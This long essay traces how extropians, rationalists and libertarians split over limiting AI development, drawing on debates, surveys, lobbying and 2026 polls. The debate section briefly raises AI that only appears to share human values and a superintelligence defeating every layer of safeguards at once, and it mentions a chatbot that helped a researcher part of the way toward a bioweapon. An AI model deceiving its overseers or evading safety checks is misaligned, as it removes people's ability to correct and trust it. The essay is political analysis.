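It also exposed a difference between opposing regulation and opposing state control. SB 1047 would have told developers in advance what they had to do and let them argue their case in court. Hayek preferred such general rules to officials' discretion because people can plan around a rule they know. More had also included the rule of law among his principles. By that standard, the withdrawal was worse than the bill that Alliance for the Future had fought. The administration's defenders can reply that the withdrawal lasted only 19 days and that the framework leaves most developers alone. Outsiders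 can't easily judge this defence. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

Some opponents of regulation had already criticised the administration on the same principles. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Ball, who had worked for the same White House a few months earlier, condemned this as an attempt to destroy a private company. Verdon objected in general to merging AI companies with the state, but the groups around him still worked alongside officials. In September, less than three months after Anthropic's models came back, Johnston found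 accounts tied to Alliance for the Future and to the White House attacking the same people.

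## Did people change their minds, or did the groups change members?

Perry Metzger, Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky all posted to the extropian list in the 1990s. By 2024 Metzger chaired a group that lobbied against AI regulation, while Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the largest computer clusters. People may have changed their minds, or newcomers with other politics may have outnumbered the veterans. Or the veterans may have disagreed all along, in ways that mattered little until companies could build powerful AI.

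Each of these explanations would leave different evidence. If people changed their minds, their later statements should contradict their earlier ones. If the groups changed members, individuals' views should stay the same while the groups' survey results shift. If the disagreement is old, the same people should already have been making the same arguments around 2000.

### Ten people over three decades

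The table gives ten people's positions on development limits, or on the most closely related question they were debating at the time. All except Peter Thiel took part in the extropian list or the Extropy Institute. Natasha Vita-More, a designer, was the institute's president in its last years.

| Person | Early position | Recent position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max More | May 2000: called relinquishment "ethically appalling" | January 2026: warned that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI | None |
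| Natasha Vita-More | 2004: led the institute when it held its summit against the precautionary principle | January 2026: preferred merging with AI to fearing it | None |
| Perry Metzger | 1996: urged cypherpunks to write encryption code before officials could act | 2024: chaired Alliance for the Future, which opposed licences for AI developers | None |
| Robin Hanson | 2008: wanted knowledge about AI to spread among competitors | 2023: opposed the six-month pause | None |
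| John Clark | March 2000: called Bill Joy's article "pretty standard Luddite stuff" | 2024: was "EXTREMELY skeptical" that regulation could work | None |
| Ben Goertzel | October 2010: wanted to build early systems openly and decide later whether to pause | 2025: rejected Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction | None visible |
| Peter Thiel | 2009: hoped technology would outrun politics | 2025: attacked Yudkowsky as an enemy of science | None, but he changed allies |
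| Nick Bostrom | 2003: argued that safety matters far more than speed if future people count | 2026: argued for speed, then a brief pause, if only living people count | Unclear |
| Anders Sandberg | August 2001: preferred improvised countermeasures to a central authority | March 2023: signed the pause letter | Towards limits |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | November 1996: wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible" | January 2026: wanted a treaty that states would enforce by bombing data centres | Reversed |

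Only Yudkowsky reversed his position. He came to fear AI in 2002 but did not call for a worldwide ban until 2023. He wanted the state to step in only after he had also lost hope in the alternatives.

Sandberg's change is smaller. He could reject a Sysop with power over all matter and sign a letter calling for a six-month pause without contradicting himself, because a pause is a much weaker measure.

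It is harder to tell whether Bostrom changed his mind. His 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, if every possible future person counts. It added that someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry. In a 2026 working paper he took that narrower view, and found that people should often move quickly to build superintelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Since he had described both views in 2003, the paper is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

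Goertzel and Clark have stayed on the same side since the 1990s. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Goertzel wrote a rebuttal. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, recommended the rebuttal to an extropian group and recalled that he, Goertzel and Yudkowsky had once shared a mailing list. In the passage Clark quotes, Goertzel accepts that nobody can be certain AI will spare humanity. He also accepts that a mind picked at random would probably not care about people, but he argues that developers will start from some version of human values instead of picking at random. Yudkowsky replies that developers can train an AI to talk as if it held those values without knowing whether it does.

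Ten people who left public records for decades are not a random sample. Writers known for one view have reasons to stick to it, and subscribers who changed their minds quietly do not appear in the table. Some of the early statements also concern other technologies, such as encryption in Metzger's case. Still, if conversion were the main cause of the split, more than one of these ten should have changed their minds.

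### Thiel's path from funder to critic

Thiel's politics hardly changed, though he can look like a convert because he funded work on AI risk and later attacked the people who did it. His foundation gave the Singularity Institute more than $1 million in total, and he was among OpenAI's first donors. In "The Education of a Libertarian", a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he described a "deadly race between politics and technology" and wanted technology to win. The Singularity Institute was not then asking governments to restrain anyone, so funding it was consistent with libertarianism.

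The people Thiel had funded later called for restrictions on AI. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*, reports that Thiel warned Altman over dinner in November 2023 that Yudkowsky had persuaded half of OpenAI's staff of his views. In autumn 2025 Thiel gave private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, who in Christian prophecy deceives and rules the world before it ends. According to press reports, he said that a modern Antichrist would want to stop all science, and he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as people of that type.

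Theology aside, Thiel argues that frightened people will accept a world government, which he considers more dangerous than the technology. Critics of the Sysop said much the same in 2000. Their argument is a good reason to ask who would enforce a ban and who could remove the enforcers, but it has no bearing on whether a superhuman AI would kill people. Thiel is an awkward person to make it, because he co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces.

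### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online at an event held by Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. Mindplex's writer, who belongs to the pro-AI camp, felt he was watching an extropian revival, with the same people discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the video, gives more of the argument.

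Yudkowsky's thesis was about black boxes, systems whose makers cannot see how they reach decisions. When More asked whether the danger came only from current language models and the way companies train them, Yudkowsky answered that any black-box method would end about as badly. He had also grown more pessimistic about transparent designs because of how he had seen people handle opaque ones. He compared research into models' inner workings to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and still improving.

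More accepted that there was a risk, but he repeated his argument from 2000 that ageing kills everyone, so deciding not to build AI also leads to deaths. He then asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, should all turn against people. He suggested that some might settle for a good enough result or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky replied that "something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would treat you the same way as something with one objective. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but will not hand you a billion dollars. This reply addresses the hope that complicated goals make an AI harmless, but it answers More's question about many AIs only if none of them has a friendly goal, or if the friendly ones are too weak to help.

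More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because they were running short of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. His point about novelty no longer held by that autumn, when AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures.

Sandberg took a position between the two. He relied on the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every safeguard has holes but an accident happens only when the holes line up. If five independent safeguards each stop 90% of failures, one failure in 100,000 gets past all five. After 10,000 failures, though, there is an almost 10% chance that at least one has got through, and Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail. The safeguards also may not be independent, since a very intelligent system might find one method that defeats them all. Yudkowsky pointed to the title of his book, which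 predicts without qualification that everyone dies.

Sandberg distinguished nuclear weapons, which need control from the top, from computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check without central direction. He thought AI might lie somewhere in between. In 2001 he had put more trust in scattered defenders. He now also worried about people using AI to make biological weapons, and said a chatbot had taken him far enough toward making one that a biosecurity researcher went pale.

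Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what would happen if somebody broke an agreement not to build AI. He described a scenario in which the United States and China bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons because they have come to fear AI more than nuclear war. Sandberg found this less fanciful than it sounded, since treaties shape what states do even when hardly anyone reads them. But he doubted that violations could be detected, because enriching uranium takes enormous plants, whereas AI needs less hardware each year to do the same work.

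Vita-More herself argued for "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to an AI's preferences as well as asking it to respect theirs. She compared it to trade, where a partner who takes everything soon has nobody to deal with. She did not see perfect agreement even among the four of them, who were good people and had known one another for decades. "We're not aligned," she said. Her example is only partly reassuring, because none of the four could overpower the other three, and the dispute is about the fear of an AI that could overpower everybody.

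They came closest to agreement on the old extropian project of improving human beings. Sandberg has long favoured whole brain emulation, copying a person's brain into software. Yudkowsky had "some hope" for this route. He imagined a hundred extremely cautious emulated people who modify one member of the group, watch that person for changes and proceed step by step. He thought this safer than building an AI because many humans are already friendly, and others can check whether they are still friendly after becoming smarter.

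Yudkowsky summed up the dispute as "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is fair about extinction, which nobody in the debate wanted. It describes More less well, because he wrote in 2000 that he would object to relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds. Others still hold that view. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called a national or global regulator of intelligence deeply off-putting in September 2026. In the passage Reece (2026) quotes, he preferred to take his chances and added, "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." Reece was not sure he agreed. Better forecasts could change Thompson's mind if they showed terrible odds, but two people with the same forecast could still disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety.

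More's side of the debate supports the idea that existing disagreements became visible. He could have given most of his speech in 2000, when it would have had no practical consequences. Yudkowsky's speech reflects a change of mind, because in 2000 he was trying to build superintelligent AI himself.

### Who joined later

LessWrong has surveyed its readers since 2009. The share who chose "libertarian" as their political label fell after 2011 and then stayed at about a quarter.

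| Year | Responses to the survey | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32.3% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25.2% |
| 2024 | 279 | 27.5% |

Part of the early fall may come from a change in the answer choices. In 2011 readers chose among five labels, while the 2023 list had eleven, including "anarchist", which 4.5% picked. Libertarians and anarchists together made up 29.7% in 2023, not far below the 2011 figure. The small rise in 2024 isn't meaningful, because only 258 people answered the question, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

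The sample was also self-selected, since people answer only if they see the link and feel like filling in a long form. *2022 Survey Results* lists a low of 61 responses in 2020 and a high of 3,083 in 2016, a difference far too large to come from changes in readership alone. In 2023 the organiser advertised the survey in one place after another to see how many people each would bring in.

With that caution, the libertarian share of LessWrong in the surveys was about the same in 2014, when hardly anyone on the forum was campaigning for limits on AI development, as in 2023, when its founder called for a worldwide ban. This is evidence against the idea that libertarians left and supporters of regulation took over. The difference between LessWrong and the extropians is larger. In the 2002 poll of the extropian list, 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. LessWrong was already much less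 libertarian by 2011, so fewer people there would reject a later call for government action on principle. Libertarians also had limited influence on the forum's views of ordinary politics. In 2014, readers rated whether taxes should be lower or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.14, slightly toward higher.

More than half of the readers who answered in 2023 had also discovered the community within the previous five years, and only 41 people, or 7.8%, had been there since the days of Overcoming Bias. Half were 29 or younger, so they were small children or not yet born in 1996, when the surviving archive of the extropian list begins. The largest group, 28.5%, came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and could have done so without ever having heard of Max More.

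Effective altruism brought in people with different politics. In a 2022 survey of about 3,500 effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities, roughly three quarters placed themselves on the left or centre left, and only about 3% on the right. These respondents also chose to take part, but self-selection could hardly explain such a wide gap. Effective altruism overlaps with LessWrong, where 28% of survey respondents in 2023 called themselves effective altruists and another 35% said "sorta". The movement also supplied much of the money for AI safety work.

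However, people within the effective altruism movement disagree about AI. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for faster AI because it would bring better medicine and more wealth to billions of people now alive. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, and many effective altruists who hold it would accept a long delay in return for a slightly safer future. The essay objects that, outside debates about AI, hardly anyone asks how a decision will turn out over billions of years. Its argument about the harm of delay is the same as More's, but it comes from within the movement that More's allies blame for the restrictions.

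The opponents of restriction recruited newcomers too. Effective accelerationism began only in 2022, so no surveys track its membership over the same period. But the largest donors to the campaign against regulation came to it from the technology business. Of the ten people in the table, only Metzger led a lobbying group against regulation.

### Libertarians who want limits, and an accelerationist who wants pacing

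Some people who generally distrust the state still favour limits on AI development, so that distrust alone does not decide where someone stands. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, founded a think tank that campaigns against regulations such as the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American ships, but he supported SB 1047. He thinks governments interfere too much with almost every other technology, and makes an exception for AI because he expects a superhuman one to kill everybody if its makers get it wrong. Yudkowsky reasons in a similar way. He was voting for Libertarians in 1999 and still opposed limits on house building in 2023, when he called for airstrikes on rogue data centres.

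Vitalik Buterin is a less clear case. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that Buterin combined ideas that people often think are in tension, and that no single slogan such as "slow down" or "go faster" described his position. Buterin did propose a cut in computing power, but only as a fallback.

None of these three men has come to trust regulators in general, but they make an exception to their usual opposition to regulation because they forecast an unusually severe danger to bystanders who never accepted the risk. A libertarian who expects gradual progress, as Hanson does, can share their principles without making that exception. Three people are too few to show how common this position is, but they do show that libertarian beliefs do not by themselves commit a person to opposing limits on AI.

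Venkatesh Rao came to support slower AI development from the opposite direction. He has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly twenty years without joining them. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) addresses people who want AI to advance quickly. Rao first published the essay on his own site on 13 September, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that unhurried work gets finished sooner.

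An accelerationist could accept a short wait if it made a much longer one less likely. Suppose a serious accident would lead governments to ban further development for ten years. A 90-day wait before each major step is about 2.5% as long as that ban, so if one such wait lowers the chance of the accident by more than 2.5 percentage points, it brings powerful AI sooner on average. This assumes that somebody survives the accident and that developers use the 90 days to make their systems safer. The same reasoning doesn't support the indefinite ban that Yudkowsky wants, because that ban wouldn't bring powerful AI sooner.

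This did not lead Rao to join the safety movement. Four days later, in *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) warned that effective altruists and rationalists were gaining power over AI in alarming ways and that others needed to check that power. He has friends among them and considers most of their aims good. But he argues that while they are skilled at expressing doubt within a model, for example by saying 60% instead of 80%, they seldom doubt the model itself, including its assumptions about what is valuable and who should set priorities. A person can therefore want AI to advance more slowly and still distrust the people best known for advocating this.

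### The "TESCREAL" account

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think the split is much less important than what the two sides share. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they group seven movements under one acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman AI), cosmism (a philosophy of spreading into space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to 20th-century eugenics. In their view, those who promise an AI paradise and those who predict an AI apocalypse both use imagined futures to justify building powerful systems and distract the public from present harms such as biased algorithms and environmental damage.

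Torres still uses the label, and in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) attributed the publicity around Coxon's resignation to an apparently coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks". That same month, Tyler Johnston suspected the other side of coordinating, on similarly ambiguous evidence.

The link with eugenics has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. But using Huxley's word did not commit the extropians to his policies, and their principle of self-direction ruled out the compulsory sterilisation that many eugenicists had supported.

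Brennan accepted part of the thesis in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite policies, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Knowing the shared assumptions makes the argument between Yudkowsky and Andreessen easier for an outsider to follow.

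Brennan objects that Torres infers a single creed from shared assumptions. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being interested in transhumanism. Brennan also denies that longtermist ethics explains the worry, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years needs no theory about future generations to object. James Hughes, who spent years opposing the extropians' politics from the left, co-wrote another reply that called the label a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible beliefs.

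Gebru and Torres are right about the common ancestry. Future leaders of both camps met on Metzger's mailing list, Thiel donated to the institute he later attacked, and in January 2026 Yudkowsky still shared the extropian hope of enhanced human minds. Brennan's reply fits the surveys better, since most LessWrong readers arrived long after the extropians and more than a third in 2023 did not consider themselves effective altruists at all. It also fits the table, in which people with much the same background reached opposite conclusions about development limits. A common ancestry cannot explain that difference, and it does not predict the policy views of people who don't share it well either. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is.

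## What does the split show about alliances in AI alignment?

People who want the same policy may refuse to work together. Torres, for example, agrees with Yudkowsky's movement on a halt but regards it as an opponent. People with conflicting principles may also end up as allies. Metzger distrusted governments, but accounts tied to the lobbying group he had chaired later attacked the same people as accounts tied to the White House did. The bundling, "bootleggers and Baptists", and polarisation models of coalitions each explain part of this history.

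### Bundling

Bundling means joining one demand to another so that people must accept or reject both. It drives away people who accept only the first.

In an invented population of 100 people, 40 fear powerful AI and accept central control of it, 30 fear it but reject central control, and 30 do not fear it. A rule that makes developers pay for the harm they cause can win 70 votes, because people who reject central control may still trust the courts. If the rule's sponsors add restrictions on what chatbots may say, the 30 who fear AI but reject central control withdraw their support, and the combined proposal loses with 40 votes.

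An extra demand can also attract people, but it helps only if it attracts more than it drives away. Some of those who do not fear AI might accept liability in order to protect children from sexual chatbots. If 20 of them joined, the package would have 60 votes, still fewer than liability alone, and if all 30 joined, the two would tie.

Max More resembles the 30 who fear AI but reject central control, since he accepted liability and opposed a "Department of AI". The 2023 pause letter combined concerns about propaganda and the loss of human control, which made it harder for such people to sign. Opponents of restrictions can also combine separate issues, as Andreessen did in his list of enemies. But this does not explain why the veterans split, because they took their positions long before any chatbot refused a request.

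In the clearest case of bundling, the tactic hurt the opponents of AI regulation. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked state laws on child safety along with laws on the most powerful models. Many conservatives who had no wish to defend SB 1047 wanted to keep the child safety laws, and the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. In the September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht attributes the defeat to popular opposition that reached senators through the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn.

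### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 Yandle published the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, which Andreessen later borrowed. His example was laws that closed bars on Sundays. The Baptists made a public case that politicians could repeat without embarrassment, and the bootleggers had money to spend on friendly politicians. Under Yandle's model, rules with both kinds of support should last longest, and their details should suit the people with money at stake. A Sunday closing law suits the bootleggers because people keep drinking but buy from them instead of from bars.

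Andreessen applied Yandle's model only to supporters of AI regulation, but it fits his own side at least as well. Metzger and Chau argued from principle, while investors and AI executives paid for most of the campaigning. As Yandle would expect, the policy details favoured the funders, because a single light federal rule suits a company that sells in every state better than it suits a believer in decentralised power.

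Safety advocates also have donors with a financial stake in the debate. Anthropic, which helps fund Public First, sells models that would be more appealing if customers valued safety more. Sincere members of both coalitions can truthfully say they held their views before the funding began.

### Does the record support the capture charge?

Sacks and Andreessen use a stronger version of the model, in which large AI companies support safety rules to shut out competitors. Testing and paperwork cost a large developer about as much as a small one, so they burden the small one more. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion run. If this version is right, the largest companies should support such rules, and the smaller companies that have to obey them should object.

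| Proposal | What the charge predicts | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models, 2023 | The largest companies support them | Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The largest companies support it | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. xAI supported it, as did Anthropic after amendments |
| Federal block on state AI laws, 2025 to 2026 | The largest companies resist it unless strict federal rules replace the state ones | OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign for it. Anthropic funded the rival network |
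| Slower frontier development, 2026 | Leading companies support it if it holds their rivals back | Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea, and Amodei drafted a plan |

Altman's proposal of May 2023 fits the charge that AI companies support regulation to keep rivals out. But a month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to ease the requirements in the EU's AI Act. The companies that favoured SB 1047 were younger and smaller than Google and Meta, nearly the reverse of the predicted pattern. Anthropic had also asked for a weaker bill, whereas a company trying to keep rivals out would want a stricter one. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's milder successor law, which most of the industry opposed. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, because a slowdown protects a leading company only if the companies behind it have to slow down too.

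Companies do seem to prefer rules they can shape or ignore. In early October 2026, Trump said several leading developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that the agreements set no consequences for breaking them. This is a milder form of capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them. It is a reason for more independent regulators and firmer penalties, the opposite of what Sacks and Andreessen conclude.

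The record therefore counts against the claim that large companies invented AI safety rules to keep out competitors, though particular clauses may still serve that purpose. Some critics treat a company's support for a rule and its opposition to the same rule as equally good proof of regulatory capture, so no evidence could count against their version of the claim.

### A community with shared funders

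The suspicion also draws on how the AI safety movement grew. In 2023, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share aims, methods and standards of evidence. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), Ahmed's team found researchers united by a commitment to preventing catastrophe, common methods and overlapping sources of funding. The community developed mostly outside universities and has its own vocabulary.

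Open Philanthropy was an especially important funder. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, puts its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a similar figure of $336 million. Campos and Schiff also describe close ties that developed between the field's members and AI companies. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became the company's first investor, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics within the movement say this grant sped up the technology they feared. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over its safety work.

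Campos and Schiff point out that such arguments are unusually hard to settle because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction, whereas environmentalists can measure river pollution to see whether a policy works. People who share a funder and cannot easily test their strategies may keep a mistaken one for a long time. Shared funding also makes the community easy to attack, because a critic can portray many organisations as one lobby. This doesn't show that its members are wrong about AI, since scientists in most small fields also share funders and methods.

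Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten research conferences from 2020 to 2025. Papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field overlooks harm to Black people. But part of the gap follows from their definitions. They put each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper about a racist model would rarely count as safety research.

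### More than two camps

Press coverage often divides people who worry about AI into those who fear extinction and those who object to present harms such as biased algorithms. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues against both stereotypes. It points out that both groups distrust technology companies, want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals. People in each group also disagree with one another about whether open models are dangerous, whether AI companies hold too much power, and how much control individuals should have over AI.

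Nine such yes-or-no questions would allow 512 combinations of views. People's answers are somewhat correlated, so they hold far fewer combinations than that, but certainly more than two. Neither stereotype fits Torres, Leahy, Buterin or Mowshowitz, for example. Bristow and colleagues reviewed a debate and did not survey a population, so their paper shows that mixed views exist but not how common they are.

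They think mixed views are useful to a society because people caricature one another more easily when opinions sort into two blocs. Mixed views also give each side more "surprising validators", people it trusts who support something it would normally dismiss. For example, a libertarian may listen to Mowshowitz on AI because he opposes the Jones Act.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) that the field divides by what people fear most. In his account, some mainly fear anarchy, in which AI lets small groups do enormous damage, so they want central control. Others mainly fear concentrated power and want AI widely spread. Atkins and Sandberg had this disagreement over the Sysop in 2001. Ngo thinks both fears are reasonable, and worries that Democrats will adopt the first and Republicans the second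 until the two camps are almost at war.

Ngo argues more broadly that the movement now affects laws and elections, but its early habits are poorly suited to politics. A failed start-up mostly hurts its founders, whereas a bad law can do harm for decades. He cites environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which made it harder to replace fossil fuels. He wants advocates to study politics and history, and to design AI rules with checks and balances like those in the US Constitution, which restrains both private violence and the government. A LessWrong reader agreed with much of the post but did not think Ngo's call for virtue gave anyone practical guidance.

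Events have also complicated Ngo's account of the parties. In June 2026 a Republican administration made Anthropic withdraw two models, a more forceful use of central control than any Democratic administration had made. Meanwhile, many people on the American left fear the power of technology companies.

### What do Democrats and Republicans want?

Voters in both parties want more regulation of AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October got similar results, which 商傳媒 breaks down by party. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI development,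 which surveyed 2,140 adults and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. YouGov (2026) had asked adults a similar question in early summer.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Supports stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | – | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Supports limits on building data centres | 69% | 55% | 43% |
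| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | about 75% | – | about 50% |
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |

Voters do not treat AI like other industries. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a November 2025 online poll of 2,257 likely voters. Asked which of two outcomes worried them more about regulating AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same one. On regulating business in general, 65% of Democrats chose one answer and 61% of Republicans chose the opposite. Demand Progress campaigns on the issue, but the two questions were so similar that it could not easily have produced this contrast by slanting the wording.

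The organised opposition therefore does not speak for the public, or even for most Republican voters. According to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 26% of registered voters approved of his handling of AI.

Support for "more regulation" doesn't show that most people agree with Yudkowsky, because the phrase could mean a warning label or a ban on large training runs. In a Politico poll summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. People also disagree about who should regulate. When Navigator let respondents pick up to three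 bodies they would trust, independent experts came first with 48%, and only 33% chose a new federal agency like the one that approves drugs. Many people who want regulation may therefore share More's dislike of a central department.

Voters also care less about AI than about other issues, which helps those in Washington who oppose AI restrictions resist majority opinion. In Navigator's October poll, 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. But AI's share was up from 7% in December 2025, so politicians may not be able to ignore the issue for much longer.

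### Have voters begun to follow their parties?

Polarisation means people take a position because their political rivals take the opposite one. It cannot explain how the extropians split, because in 2000 no party had a position on superhuman AI and both sides of the argument were mostly libertarian. Polarisation may explain more of what happened after September 2026, when Trump called fears of AI taking over a hoax.

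Polls about the speed of AI development give some evidence of this. In YouGov's poll, Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, after Coxon's resignation and Trump's reply, the gap in the AP-NORC poll was about 25 points, mostly because fewer Republicans were worried. The two polls used different wording and methods, so part of the change may not be real. A single pollster would have to repeat the same question to measure the real change.

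Voters' trust in regulators already depends on who holds office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats still want more regulation, so their doubts seem to concern the people who would carry it out.

Neither party had a clear lead on AI in the spring. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in April, and they preferred the Democrats on the issue by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage, but in the AP-NORC poll about four in ten adults trusted neither party. The political scientist Matt Levendusky said that concern about AI "offers real potential rewards to either party" (Miami Herald,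 2026). If one party gains those rewards, the other has a reason to oppose its AI proposals.

### A broad alliance or a narrow demand?

Safety advocates disagree about how to use this public support. Some want to ally with everyone who has a grievance against AI companies. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the companies' power is the root of AI's harms, existential or not. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the practical case for such alliances. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, and in a 2025 survey extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy, an organiser quoted in the article, says the movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with people who care about jobs, surveillance, children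 and data centres.

This strategy can lose supporters, as the invented example illustrates, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll provides real figures for estimating how many. Among Republicans, 61% support stricter regulation of AI and 43% support limits on data centres. If people back a package only when they like both parts, at most 43% of Republicans would back one that combines the two. Some would accept a part they dislike in exchange for the other, so actual support could be higher.

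Leicht expects other problems. He argues that a mass movement needs simple, lasting demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement organised around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be making an unworkable demand. Larger causes, such as hostility to big business, could also take over the movement, which might then stop campaigning about extinction. He predicted that opponents would use the movement's most extreme members against the rest of it, and would dismiss real public concern as the product of paid organisers.

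Some of what Leicht feared has happened. In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about AI and extinction. The activist group PauseAI, whose online forum the man had used, condemned the attack. In September, accounts on X accused the safety movement of running a paid campaign. Leicht also feared that the movement's growth would reduce public support, but that has not happened yet. In Navigator's polls, the share of people wanting more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026.

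Others recommend making the narrowest possible demand. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a LessWrong essay, imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which would lead listeners to doubt the warning about the asteroid. The essay accepts that limits on computing power, licences and treaties are political, but asks advocates to stay silent on everything else, keep their organisations non-partisan and recruit supporters in both parties. It cites climate change as a warning. Fossil fuel companies had an interest in presenting climate change as a left-wing cause, and climate activists made this easier by taking up many other causes, so sceptical conservatives saw climate action as part of a package they disliked.

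Readers of the essay disagreed about whether people who fear AI should have joined the left instead. One argued that they should have, because it would have made them warier of working for AI companies. Another replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and so doesn't believe it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

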